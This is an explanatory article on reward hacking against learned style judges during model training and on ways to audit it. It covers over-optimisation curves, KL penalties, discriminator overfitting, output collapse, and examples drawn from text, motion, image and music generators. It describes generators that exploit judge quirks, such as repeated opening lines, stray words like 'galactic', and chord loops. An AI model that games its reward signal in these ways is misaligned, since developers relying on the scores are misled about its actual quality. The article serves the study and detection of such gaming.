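# Checking learned judges of style for gaming during model training

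## What a learned judge of style is and how a model can game it

A learned judge of style is a machine-learning model that scores a text for a quality such as tone, wit or likeness to human writing. Developers of language models use these judges in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes many outputs, each receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes the outputs with higher rewards more probable. The model being trained is the generator, which much of the literature calls the "policy". The style judge is a type of reward model.

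The score is only a proxy for the intended quality. If a judge happens to give high marks to long sentences, the algorithm will make long sentences more probable, whether or not readers like the result. Researchers call it exploitation, gaming or reward hacking when the score rises because of features that do not carry the intended quality. This happened at OpenAI when a reward for a "Nerdy" personality spread mentions of goblins through its models' answers. The generator doesn't have to intend to cheat, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well.

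### Why there is no test to run

Reinforcement learning works most reliably when a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem that has a known result or code that must pass tests. *StoryAlign* (2026), a study of reward models for stories, contrasts writing with such tasks because writing has no standard solution. A program can count adverbs or measure sentence length, but a dull text can pass any such check. Written criteria, or rubrics, can cover more, but a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, as Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Human readers could supply the reward directly if there were enough of them, but Baldo and colleagues' training of a story-writing model, a fairly short run of 200 steps with 512 outputs each, produced more than 100,000 texts.

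So developers train a model to judge style, which is difficult. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) assembled 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length so that they differed only in subjective quality. It reports that accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, and concludes that preference models mainly learn to detect errors.

### Three ways to build the judge

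Learned judges of style are usually trained on human preferences. *RLMR* (2025) describes a writing judge trained on 200,000 examples, each with a prompt and two responses, one of which a person had picked as better based on criteria that included quality and style. *LitBench* (2025) took its preferences from Reddit votes on stories and found that judges trained on these preferences beat general language models that were only instructed to grade.

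Training on pairs normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the judge's score of text y in answer to prompt x, y⁺ for the text that people preferred and y⁻ for the other. The model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y⁺ preferred) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

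The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the judge scores the preferred text two points above the other, the formula gives a 0.88 probability that it is preferred, and the loss is 0.13. If the judge scores it two points below, the loss is 2.13. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. The formula also includes which text was preferred, but not the reason. If the preferred texts in the data are mostly longer, a judge can therefore reduce its loss by scoring longer texts higher, just as it can by scoring wittier texts higher.

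A developer can train a judge of one author's style without preference data. A network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training adjusts the network until passages by the same author lie close together and passages by different authors lie far apart. The reward is then the closeness of an output to the author's own passages, for example the cosine of the angle between the output's embedding and the author's average embedding, which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. Closeness depends on whatever sets the author apart in the training collection, which can include subject matter, so a judge of a sea novelist's style may reward mentions of ships. The reward also pushes outputs on every subject toward the same target and does not favour variety.

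A discriminator learns to tell reference texts, such as essays by people, from the generator's outputs. It learns to estimate D(y), the probability that text y is a reference text, by minimizing −log D(reference) − log(1 − D(output)). The generator's reward is D(y) or its logarithm. The discriminator can lower its loss by using any reliable difference between the two kinds of text, including differences that no reader cares about. If the references have curly quotation marks and the generator writes straight ones, the discriminator can tell them apart by the marks alone, and the generator can raise its reward by switching to curly ones. Developers may freeze the discriminator or keep retraining it on the generator's newest outputs, which affects how long such a trick works.

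### One update, with four scores

Several of the training runs discussed here use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. For each prompt the generator writes a group of outputs, and the algorithm rewards each one by how far it stands above the group's average. Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a lighthouse, the generator writes four, and the judge scores them 1, 3, 3 and 9. The mean is 4. The advantages, each score minus the mean, are −3, −1, −1 and +5. The original method also divides by the standard deviation, here exactly 3, which gives −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. (Baldo and colleagues leave the division out.)

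The algorithm then raises the probability of every word in the fourth story and lowers the probability of the words in the other three, in proportion to these numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the full objective, which includes a clipping rule to keep each update small. With the limit at 20%, if a word in the fourth story had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% doesn't improve the objective any further in that update.

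The update reinforces everything in the story that scored 9, including the plot, the first line and the punctuation, regardless of what earned the score. Suppose that, a few hundred steps later, all four stories open with the same line and the judge gives each story two points for it. The group's mean also rises by two, so the points cancel when the mean is subtracted from each score. The scores no longer make the line more or less likely, so the habit stays. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which all scores in a group are equal and the learning signal vanishes.

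Developers usually add a brake. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the generator's word probabilities have moved from those of a starting model, and training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(generator ‖ starting model)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is there because a generator that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the judge's errors. The same work gives the cost for a single word: β times the difference between the logarithms of its new and old probabilities. A word that went from 1% to 50% costs 3.9β each time it appears.

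The penalty limits how far the trained generator moves from the starting model. It applies equally to real improvements and tricks, and a narrow trick can incur only a small penalty. Suppose the starting model wrote a certain opening line once in 1,000 outputs and the trained generator writes it in half of them, with nothing else changed. The KL divergence is about 2.8, so at β = 0.05 the habit lowers the reward by 0.14 points per output on average. In a group whose scores run from 1 to 9, even a small increase in the judge's scores for outputs with that line will outweigh the penalty.

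### Overfitting, over-optimisation and collapse

These words refer to different failures, though people often use them loosely to mean "the judge went wrong". A measurement that detects one failure can miss the others.

Suppose a judge ranks 95% of its training pairs correctly but only 70% of fresh pairs from the same source. Guessing would get 50%, so the judge's advantage over guessing falls from 45 points to 20 on fresh pairs. This is overfitting, which means the judge has memorised particulars of its training pairs. The developer can detect it before the generator produces any text by measuring the judge's accuracy on pairs set aside before the judge was trained.

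A hypothetical judge is right on 78% of its training pairs and 78% of fresh ones, so it has not overfitted. A developer trains a generator against it and asks outside readers, whose opinions don't affect the reward, to rate samples out of ten.

| Training step | Judge's average score | Outside readers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| 200 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| 300 | 3.4 | 5.8 |

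From step 100 on, the reward rises while the quality falls, which is known as over-optimisation. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this from overfitting, where the two diverging numbers measure the same task on different data. In over-optimisation, the metric itself was never quite right. The judge's accuracy on fresh pairs didn't reveal the problem because those pairs resemble the training pairs, and by step 300 the generator is writing texts that resemble neither. To see the failure, a developer has to have an outside judge, human or model, rate outputs from several points in the run.

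Baldo and colleagues saw the same thing in an experiment on counselling replies. They added about 15,000 pairs aimed at the tricks their generator had found and retrained the judge. Its test accuracy barely rose, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and the next generator still gamed it, mostly with different tricks.

Collapse can leave both of these measurements unchanged. For example, outside ratings could hold at 7.0 throughout a run while the number of outputs that begin with the same sentence, out of 200 written for different prompts, rises from 2 to 100. A reader who sees one text at a time has no reason to mark it down. Detecting the collapse requires comparing outputs with one another, for instance by counting how many share the most common opening, and making the same count on the starting model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that 94% of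 the stories one of their generators produced at its best-rated point had the same opening line.

These failures contribute to one another. Lambert lists estimation error from an overfitted judge as a possible source of over-optimisation, and over-optimisation can occur alongside collapse. When Baldo and colleagues trained a story writer on a judge's score alone, that score kept rising while the score on an outside writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic".

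### Where the rise-then-fall curve comes from

The standard source for the curve in the table is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton wanted to measure how far a generator can be optimized against a learned judge before quality suffers. Doing this with people would have taken an enormous number of ratings, so they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people and treated its score as the true quality.

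The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" judges, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against a proxy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling (generating n outputs and keeping the one the proxy scores highest), tracking the gold score throughout. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose for a while and then fell.

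They fitted simple formulas to the gold score R, with d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

In these formulas, a describes the early gain and b describes the damage that comes with distance. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using results with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

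Random noise in the judge's scores cannot cause the fall in quality. If the proxy score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of quality on average, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to texts outside the range of the judge's training data, where the link between score and quality weakens. In their example, longer answers were better throughout the training data, and the judge keeps giving higher scores to longer answers after extra length has stopped helping.

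Proxies held up better when they were larger or trained on more data, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size barely beat chance. A larger generator did not over-optimise more. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Lambert contradicts this, writing that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues base their finding on measurements, though they warn that it may depend on their training settings.

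Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate judge, and the formula from reinforcement learning still fitted. Correcting for length did not solve the problem. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from written criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

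A limit on training can be too loose or too tight. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a formula that accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation. In their theory, the optimal KL distance also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a limit that suits one judge may be far too loose for another trained on fewer. Their tests selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed generator and did not train one. Raychev and colleagues varied β in a related training method from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the weakest restraint gave the best-rated stories within the length of their runs, so a tight limit can stop training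 well before the generator's output is at its best.

### Auditing without a gold score

Gao and colleagues could see the downturn because they had defined the true reward themselves. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the gap between true and proxy reward as Δ = r* − r̃ in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Nobody can compute this gap for style, because r* is unobserved. In mathematics, correct answers can serve as the true reward. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used them in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* to measure over-optimisation as the area between the proxy and true curves. Prose has no correct answer to check against, readers disagree about it, and Reddit votes measure a story's popularity among the people who happened to see it.

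Any "gold" model for style is therefore one more learned judge. The one in Raychev and colleagues' study agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of unseen human-written pairs, but that does not show it can rank a trained generator's stories. When they used another language model to check one of the judge's main verdicts, the side the judge had favoured won 42 of 80 comparisons, little better than chance. Lambert reports a cheaper substitute from earlier work by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in half and trained a judge on each half. They then trained a generator against the first judge and tracked its scores from the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first judge stopped carrying over to the second. The method catches errors peculiar to one half of the data but misses any bias that runs through both halves, because both judges will have learned it. People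 remain the best outside judges, but they are slow and expensive, and few are available.

No single number can show whether a model is gaming its judge, so an auditor can examine the judge, the training run and the outputs. The judge is the easiest to examine. An auditor can measure its accuracy on fresh pairs, or change one feature of a text, such as its length, and see how far the score moves. But good results on these tests are weak evidence that the judge will train a good generator. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that write out their reasoning before a verdict with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs, but the judges that answered at once trained the better-rated generator in seven of eight settings. Kim and colleagues also found that judges' scores on existing benchmarks poorly predicted the quality of the resulting generators.

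During training, an auditor can plot the reward alongside an outside judge's ratings and the KL distance, and save copies of the generator to return to if the reward and the ratings diverge. This requires an outside judge that does not make the same errors as the training judge.

A repeated habit looks harmless in any one text, so reviewers need to read many outputs from unrelated prompts and compare them with the starting model's. They should also read the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In Baldo and colleagues' story-writing run, the judge scored only the finished stories, yet the share of reasoning traces that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, grew from 1% to 59%.

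## Checks developed for animation, image and music generators

People recognise a natural walk at once, but no formula measures how natural it looks. Animators have long faced this problem, and developers of writing models now face a similar one with style. In *AMP* (short for "adversarial motion priors"), Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained a discriminator on recorded movement and used its score as a reward. Their generator is a neural network that sets target joint positions 30 times a second for a body in a physics simulation. They trained it to move a humanoid, a Tyrannosaurus and a dog.

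### A style reward for simulated characters

The character has a task, such as walking to a target or dribbling a ball, and a style in which to do it. Peng and colleagues gave the two equal weight:

reward = 0.5 × task reward + 0.5 × style reward

The task reward is a simple formula, for instance one that rises as the character nears the requested speed. The style reward comes from the discriminator, which receives two consecutive moments of movement, described by joint angles, velocities and the positions of the hands and feet. Training pushes its output D toward +1 for moments from the recorded clips and toward −1 for moments from the character. The style reward is then

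style reward = max[ 0, 1 − 0.25 · (D − 1)² ]

A movement with D = 1, the target for real clips, earns the full reward of 1. One with D = 0 earns 0.75 and one with D = −1 earns nothing. The reward also falls as D rises above 1, so D = 2 earns only 0.75 and the character gains nothing by scoring above the target. A judge trained on preference pairs has no such ceiling, so a generator can keep pushing its score up.

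The discriminator is a co-trained judge, so it keeps learning from the character's newest movements. Peng and colleagues found this kind of training unstable and attributed part of the instability to the slope of the discriminator's score. Suppose the character has learned a stride that matches the clips exactly, but the score would still rise if the stride were a little longer. Training then pushes the character to a longer stride that no actor made. The discriminator learns to give the long stride a lower score, the character shortens its stride again, and the two can oscillate for a long time.

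A gradient penalty reduces this. It adds a term to the discriminator's loss:

(w / 2) × average of ‖∇D‖² over recorded movements

Here ∇D is the slope of the score with respect to the movement's features, and w is the weight of the penalty, set to 10. The penalty flattens the score around real examples, so a character that already moves like them can gain little more by changing its movement. The score still slopes elsewhere, and the character needs those slopes to learn to move like the examples. When the researchers disabled parts of the system one at a time, the gradient penalty proved the most important. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training and the finished characters' movements had visible flaws.

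Peng and colleagues report two failures that look much like gaming. In one experiment, they removed the velocities from the discriminator's input and trained the character to roll. It learned to hold a fixed pose on the ground instead. The discriminator still received two consecutive poses, from which speed can in principle be calculated, but these were not enough to prevent the failure. Restoring the velocities fixed the problem. In the other case, the character was supposed to learn a front flip but learned to shuffle forward without falling over, even with the velocities included. They describe this as a local optimum, a behavior that small changes don't improve.

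They also used a measure that played no part in the reward. When the goal was to imitate a single clip, they lined up the character's movement with the clip in time and computed the average distance between corresponding joints. This error was 0.067 metres for a cartwheel and 0.425 metres for the front flip. A controller trained to follow the front-flip clip directly had an error of 0.278 metres, so the movement was hard for that method too. The measure needs a single clip to serve as the correct answer, so it can't be used when a character has to cross an obstacle course "in the style of" many clips.

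Peng and colleagues say their method is prone to mode collapse. Given a large and varied set of clips, the character tends to imitate a few of them and ignore the rest, including some that would suit the task better. They do not measure the collapse, and the style reward cannot measure it because it scores short moments of movement separately.

The task reward can restore some variety. The largest set held 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, about seven minutes in all. A character trained on it walked when the requested speed was about 1 metre per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at 4.5. It earned 0.90 of the maximum task reward, while a character trained on walking clips alone earned 0.46. The character needed several gaits to do well at this task. A short-story prompt usually has no comparable requirement, so a text generator can keep writing one kind of story without losing any reward.

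### Measuring whether the discriminator has memorised its examples

Image researchers had studied co-trained judges closely because they used them in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator and a discriminator train against each other. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the discriminator has few real images to learn from. They trained the same system on subsets of a collection of 70,000 face photographs and tracked quality with the Fréchet inception distance, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is lower for better generators.

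Every run improved at first, but then progress stopped and the distance started to rise. This happened earlier with fewer photographs. The discriminator's scores for real and generated images overlapped at first, then drifted apart as it grew more confident. Its scores for real photographs outside the training set also drifted toward those for generated images, because it was learning to recognise its training photographs.

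Karras and colleagues turned this into an overfitting ratio:

ratio = (mean score on training images − mean score on held-out images) / (mean score on training images − mean score on generated images)

Suppose the discriminator's mean scores are 2.0 for training images, 0.5 for held-out images and −1.0 for generated images. The ratio is (2.0 − 0.5) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.5, so half of the gap between real and generated images disappears when the real images are new to the discriminator. The ratio is 0 if the discriminator scores held-out images like training images, and 1 if it scores them like generated ones.

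The ratio can reveal memorisation that accuracy does not. If every held-out image in the example scored 0.5 and the cut-off between "real" and "generated" were 0, the discriminator would still classify them all correctly.

Karras and colleagues found that, without a remedy for overfitting, the discriminator came to rely on only a handful of features, which left the generator free to produce images that were otherwise nonsensical. A generator can therefore game an overfitted judge while the two are still training together.

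The calculation needs only three averages, so developers can also apply it to a discriminator that scores a chatbot's answers. The held-out examples must come from the same source as the training examples. If a discriminator is trained on essays from one magazine and tested on held-out essays from another, a high ratio may reflect a difference in subject matter. The discriminator must also score training and generated examples clearly differently. If their mean scores are 0.2 and 0.1, a shift of 0.05 in the held-out mean changes the ratio by 0.5.

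The ratio also depends on the generator. In the example above, if the mean for generated images fell from −1.0 to −4.0 and the other two means did not change, the ratio would halve to 0.25, although the discriminator had memorised just as much. Recording all three means alongside the ratio is safer.

A low ratio does not show that the judge measures the right quality. A discriminator that relies on curly quotation marks will have a ratio close to 0, because new human essays contain them too, but the generator can still game it.

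Karras and colleagues included this ratio mainly for comparison, because developers with little data may not want to set any aside. In most of their experiments, they instead averaged the signs of the scores on training images, counting each positive score as +1 and each negative one as −1. This requires no held-out images. They aimed for an average of 0.6, which means positive scores on 80% of the training images. The method works because, with their loss function, the scores of real and generated images move apart symmetrically around zero. The average would be meaningless for a judge trained on preference pairs, because its scores have no natural zero.

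To reduce overfitting, they randomly rotated, shifted or recoloured the images that the discriminator received, both real and generated. This makes individual photographs harder to memorise. During training, a program repeatedly checked the overfitting measure and adjusted the probability of each distortion to keep the measure near its target. The generator still learned to produce undistorted images as long as that probability stayed below about 0.8.

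*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, reports that overfitting no longer occurred with this method even on small datasets. In the original results, however, training with 2,000 photographs pushed the probability past the safe limit toward the end, and image quality had begun to decline once the probability passed about 0.5. With 140,000 images (the 70,000 photographs and their mirror images), every type of distortion made the results worse. The right amount of protection depends on the data, so there is good reason to measure overfitting before treating it.

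### Estimating how many different outputs a generator has

Even when a discriminator has not overfitted, the generator can collapse to a limited set of images. Earlier theoretical work by Arora and colleagues showed that such a generator can fool a discriminator almost completely, and that the number of distinct images it needs grows only slightly faster than the size of the discriminator. These images need not be copies of training images, so a search for copies can miss the collapse. Arora and Zhang (2017) looked for a way to estimate the number of distinct images in practice in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*

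They used the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly over one half, although there are 365 possible birthdays. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, the probability that a batch of s outputs contains a repeat is approximately

1 − exp( −s(s − 1) / 2N )

If batches of s outputs contain a repeat half the time, the generator has N ≈ s(s − 1) / 1.386 distinct outputs. For batches of 23, this gives 23 × 22 / 1.386 ≈ 365.

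The auditor generates a batch of images, and a program picks out the 20 or so most similar pairs. A person then checks those pairs for duplicates. The auditor repeats this with new batches of different sizes to find the size at which about half of the batches contain a duplicate. This saves a lot of labour, since a batch of 400 images contains 79,800 pairs and the person examines only about 20.

Arora and Zhang square the batch size, which gives 529 for a batch of 23. This overstates the number by about 45%, but their conclusions concern orders of magnitude. They tested generators trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Two produced duplicates in at least half of batches of about 400, which implies at most 160,000 distinct faces by their rule and about 115,000 by the fuller formula. A third needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates that often, which implies about a million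 faces by their rule and 720,000 by the fuller formula. The training photographs most similar to the duplicates were clearly different pictures, so the generators had not simply memorised the collection.

The amount of variety also differed greatly within a single generator. Arora and Zhang tested another model separately on ten classes of small photographs. Duplicates appeared in batches of 50 for cars and frogs, but took batches of 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. By their rule, the model could produce about 2,500 different cars and 250,000 different aeroplanes. A test on mixed outputs would have hidden this difference, so an auditor should also test each type of prompt separately.

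The calculation assumes that outputs are drawn independently and, as *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out, that all outputs are equally likely. Suppose a generator produces one particular image 10% of the time and otherwise never repeats an image. A batch of 20 will contain that image at least twice in about 61% of cases, and the formula will give an estimate of a few hundred distinct images or fewer when the true number is enormous. Arora and Zhang answer that such unevenness is itself a failure of training. That is fair, so an auditor should treat N as a rough measure of effective variety and also look at which outputs repeat.

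The test also depends on finding near-duplicates well, because images from these generators almost never match pixel for pixel. If the program overlooks similar pairs, the person finds fewer duplicates and the estimate of N is too high. Arora and Zhang therefore treat their figures as upper bounds. The method failed on blurry images, where nobody could say whether two faces were the same. On bedroom pictures, the program mainly found pairs that shared a pattern of visual noise, which appeared in 43 of 900 images. For stories, the auditor would have to decide beforehand whether a shared opening or a shared plot counts as a repeat.

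In a rough experiment, Arora and Zhang also varied the size of the discriminator. The variety of the generator's output grew almost in proportion to that size, then levelled off. A small judge may therefore allow more collapse than a large one trained on the same examples.

### Repetitive chords in live accompaniment

Researchers saw a music generator collapse when it was trained on a learned reward, added a discriminator to prevent this and asked people to compare the results. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords under a live melody. The model must choose each chord before it hears the note the chord will accompany.

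They first trained the model to predict the chords in collections of pop and folk songs. This version did poorly in live playing, because finished songs contain few mistakes and the model had never practised recovering from one. It gets that practice in reinforcement learning, where it accompanies a melody from start to finish and frozen judges score how well the chords fit. One type of judge embeds the melody and the chords and measures how close the embeddings are. Another estimates the probability that the melody and chords belong together rather than being paired at random.

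These rewards produced harmonious but dull accompaniment. Simple chords that fit most melodies scored well every time, and the model kept using them. One musician who played with an earlier system of this kind, from *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". The reward already penalized playing one chord more than four times in a row, but a model can avoid that penalty by alternating between two chords. A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse either, although its weight was small (β = 0.001).

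Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that receives only the chords and estimates the probability D that they come from a real song. It adds −log(1 − D) to the reward, which is 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 2.30 when D is 0.9. A tedious alternation of two chords may suit the melody, but it rarely appears in real songs, so the discriminator can learn to give it a low D.

A discriminator that learns too fast gives almost every output a reward near zero, which leaves the generator nothing to learn from, so the timing of the discriminator's updates matters. Training lasted for 1,000 generator updates. During the first 200, the warm-up, the discriminator was updated once for every five generator updates, or 40 times in all. After that, it was updated only when its average reward to the generator over the last three generator updates exceeded 1.0, which happened only 27 times in the remaining 800. A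 single output earns 1.0 when D is about 0.63, so the discriminator stayed frozen until the generator's chords were passing as real reasonably often. This rule limits how far the generator can get by fooling a fixed version of the judge, since the generator's success triggers the next update.

To measure harmony, the researchers computed the share of moments at which the melody note belonged to the chord being played. For diversity they used the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct patterns in a set. Four chord sequences with nothing in common score 4, and two pairs of identical sequences score 2. The score is the exponential of an entropy computed from the similarities between all the sequences. (The paper describes it as the entropy itself, but that could not produce values near 29 for sets of this size.)

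| Method | Test melodies: harmony | Test melodies: diversity | Unseen collection: harmony | Unseen collection: diversity | Live sessions: harmony | Live sessions: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 | 0.448 | 12.5 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 | 0.462 | 9.8 |
| New method without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 | not tested | not tested |
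| New method with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 | 0.467 | 11.8 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 | – | – |

The two versions of the new method differ only in whether they use the discriminator, so comparing them isolates its effect. On the test melodies, the discriminator raised diversity from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of the original songs. Over three repeated training runs, diversity averaged 20.9 without it and 25.5 with it, with standard deviations of about 1.1 and 1.5. The gain in harmony was smaller and less certain, and ReaLchords was slightly more harmonious on the unseen collection. When Wu and colleagues replaced their training algorithm with a variant of GRPO, diversity collapsed further, to 16.9 without the discriminator, and adding the discriminator raised it to 26.6.

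A model's diversity score is best judged against the score of the reference material, because poor choices can also raise it. On the unseen collection, the model trained only on prediction scored 16.4, well above the original songs, because it chose many of its chords poorly.

The Vendi Score, which measures diversity, also has a weakness as an outside check because it uses embeddings from one of the judges that supplied the training reward. If that judge is insensitive to some kind of repetition, the score may miss it too. Counting distinct chords or chord changes would avoid this problem, as would using embeddings from a model that played no part in training.

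In further experiments, doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony on the test melodies from 0.497 to 0.456 and did not raise diversity. When Wu and colleagues removed the fixed rules from the reward, the model began to produce sequences that broke the format for writing chords, and the discriminator did not prevent it. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences made the chords valid again. A program can check the format of a sequence exactly, so there is no reason to leave that check to a learned judge.

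In another experiment, they gave the discriminator the melody as well as the chords, and diversity on the test melodies fell from 26.6 to 23.5. They suspect that the extra information made it easier to memorise particular songs. Karras and colleagues' ratio could test this directly by comparing the discriminator's scores on training songs with its scores on held-out ones.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems: the model trained only on prediction, ReaLchords and the full new method. Wu and colleagues describe this as a blind test in their conference slides, and write in the paper that the systems were anonymous and their order varied between participants. With each system, the musicians played a set melody, improvised through a key change and improvised together with the model. They then rated on a five-point scale how well the harmony matched, how quickly the model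 adapted and how much control they felt they had.

The new method had the highest average rating on all three questions. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant at the 5% level for speed of adaptation and for control, but not for how well the harmony matched. No question covered variety, though the musicians raised it in their comments. The musicians never played with the version that lacked only the discriminator. ReaLchords lacked the discriminator, but it was also trained on one collection of songs instead of three, and its reward had no term to encourage varied choices. The ratings therefore support the new method as a whole, and the evidence for the discriminator itself comes from the simulated sessions.

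## A frozen judge of Mark Twain's style

A frozen judge takes less compute than a co-trained one because the developer trains it only once. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Bahja and colleagues, 2025) used one to train a language model with 8 billion parameters to write like Mark Twain. The judge scored how similar each new story was to a passage of Twain's, and GRPO reinforced the stories with the highest scores.

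The first version of the study, from December 2025, covers Twain alone. Liu and colleagues then revised it for CoNLL 2026, a conference on computational language learning, replacing the judge and adding Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy. The revision fixed some weaknesses and introduced others.

### Making training pairs by rewriting sentences

A judge trained only on "same author" and "different author" pairs may give nearly everything a score close to 0 or 1. Every output from a generator that has just begun to imitate Twain would then score close to 0. Liu and colleagues wanted scores that rise gradually as the imitation improves, which requires training pairs of intermediate similarity. They made these by masking sentences and having a language model write replacements.

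In the revised version, a program takes a passage of at least ten sentences and removes between 10% and 90% of them. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B then fills the gaps one after another. For example, if the program removes 30% of a 20-sentence passage, the result has 14 sentences by the author and six by the model.

The passages come from 978 books by 489 authors in Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. Both passages in a pair belong to the same subject category, such as adventure stories, so the judge cannot tell authors apart by broad subject. Same-author pairs come from different books, so character names help the judge much less. No author appears in both the training and test sets.

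Untouched passages by the same author get the label 1 and untouched passages by different authors get 0. For rewritten pairs, where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of sentences replaced in each passage, the label is

[ (1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²) ]², rounded to the nearest tenth

Two passages by the same author with 30% of each replaced are labeled (0.91 × 0.91)² = 0.69, or about 0.7. Two passages by different authors with half of each replaced are labeled 0.3. Same-author pairs always have labels above 0.5, and different-author pairs always have labels below it. Liu and colleagues exclude 0.5 because they consider it too ambiguous.

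Under this rule, if the program replaces 40% of one author's passage and 50% of another's, the label is 0.4. If it replaces 60% and 70%, the label falls to 0.1, although GPT-oss-20B has now written most of both passages and they probably sound more alike. The lower label may help by teaching the judge not to count a language model's habits as a likeness between authors. But the labels come from a formula, and readers might not agree that pairs marked 0.4 are more alike in style than pairs marked 0.1. Asking a few readers to rank pairs from each level would show whether they agree.

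### How well the judge separated authors

Liu and colleagues tested their judges with two measures. The gap is the average similarity of same-author pairs minus that of different-author pairs. For the overlap, they took the middle half of the scores in each group and measured how much of the narrower range lay inside the other. The revised version compares four judges, each built on an existing embedding model:

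| Embedding model | Gap before training | Gap after | Overlap before | Overlap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-large | 0.057 | 0.406 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT | 0.070 | 0.306 | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| BGE-M3 | 0.051 | 0.285 | 25.8% | 0.1% |
| Nomic | 0.051 | 0.246 | 18.7% | 4.0% |

Before training, all four models gave nearly everything similar scores because their developers had built them to match texts by meaning. ModernBERT separated authors best at that stage, but GTE-large overtook it after training, and Liu and colleagues chose GTE-large for the revised version.

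It is uncertain how much it improved, because the paper's appendix does not match this table. The appendix's figures for GTE-large, averaged over six passage lengths, give a gap of about 0.02 before training and 0.28 after. Training clearly helped by either set of figures.

An overlap of zero is also less impressive than it sounds, because the measure leaves out the lowest quarter of same-author scores and the highest quarter of different-author scores, which are where a judge makes its mistakes.

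The December version used five other embedding models. After training, their averages over the same six lengths were:

| Embedding model | Different authors | Same author | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| MPNet | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| StyleDistance | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

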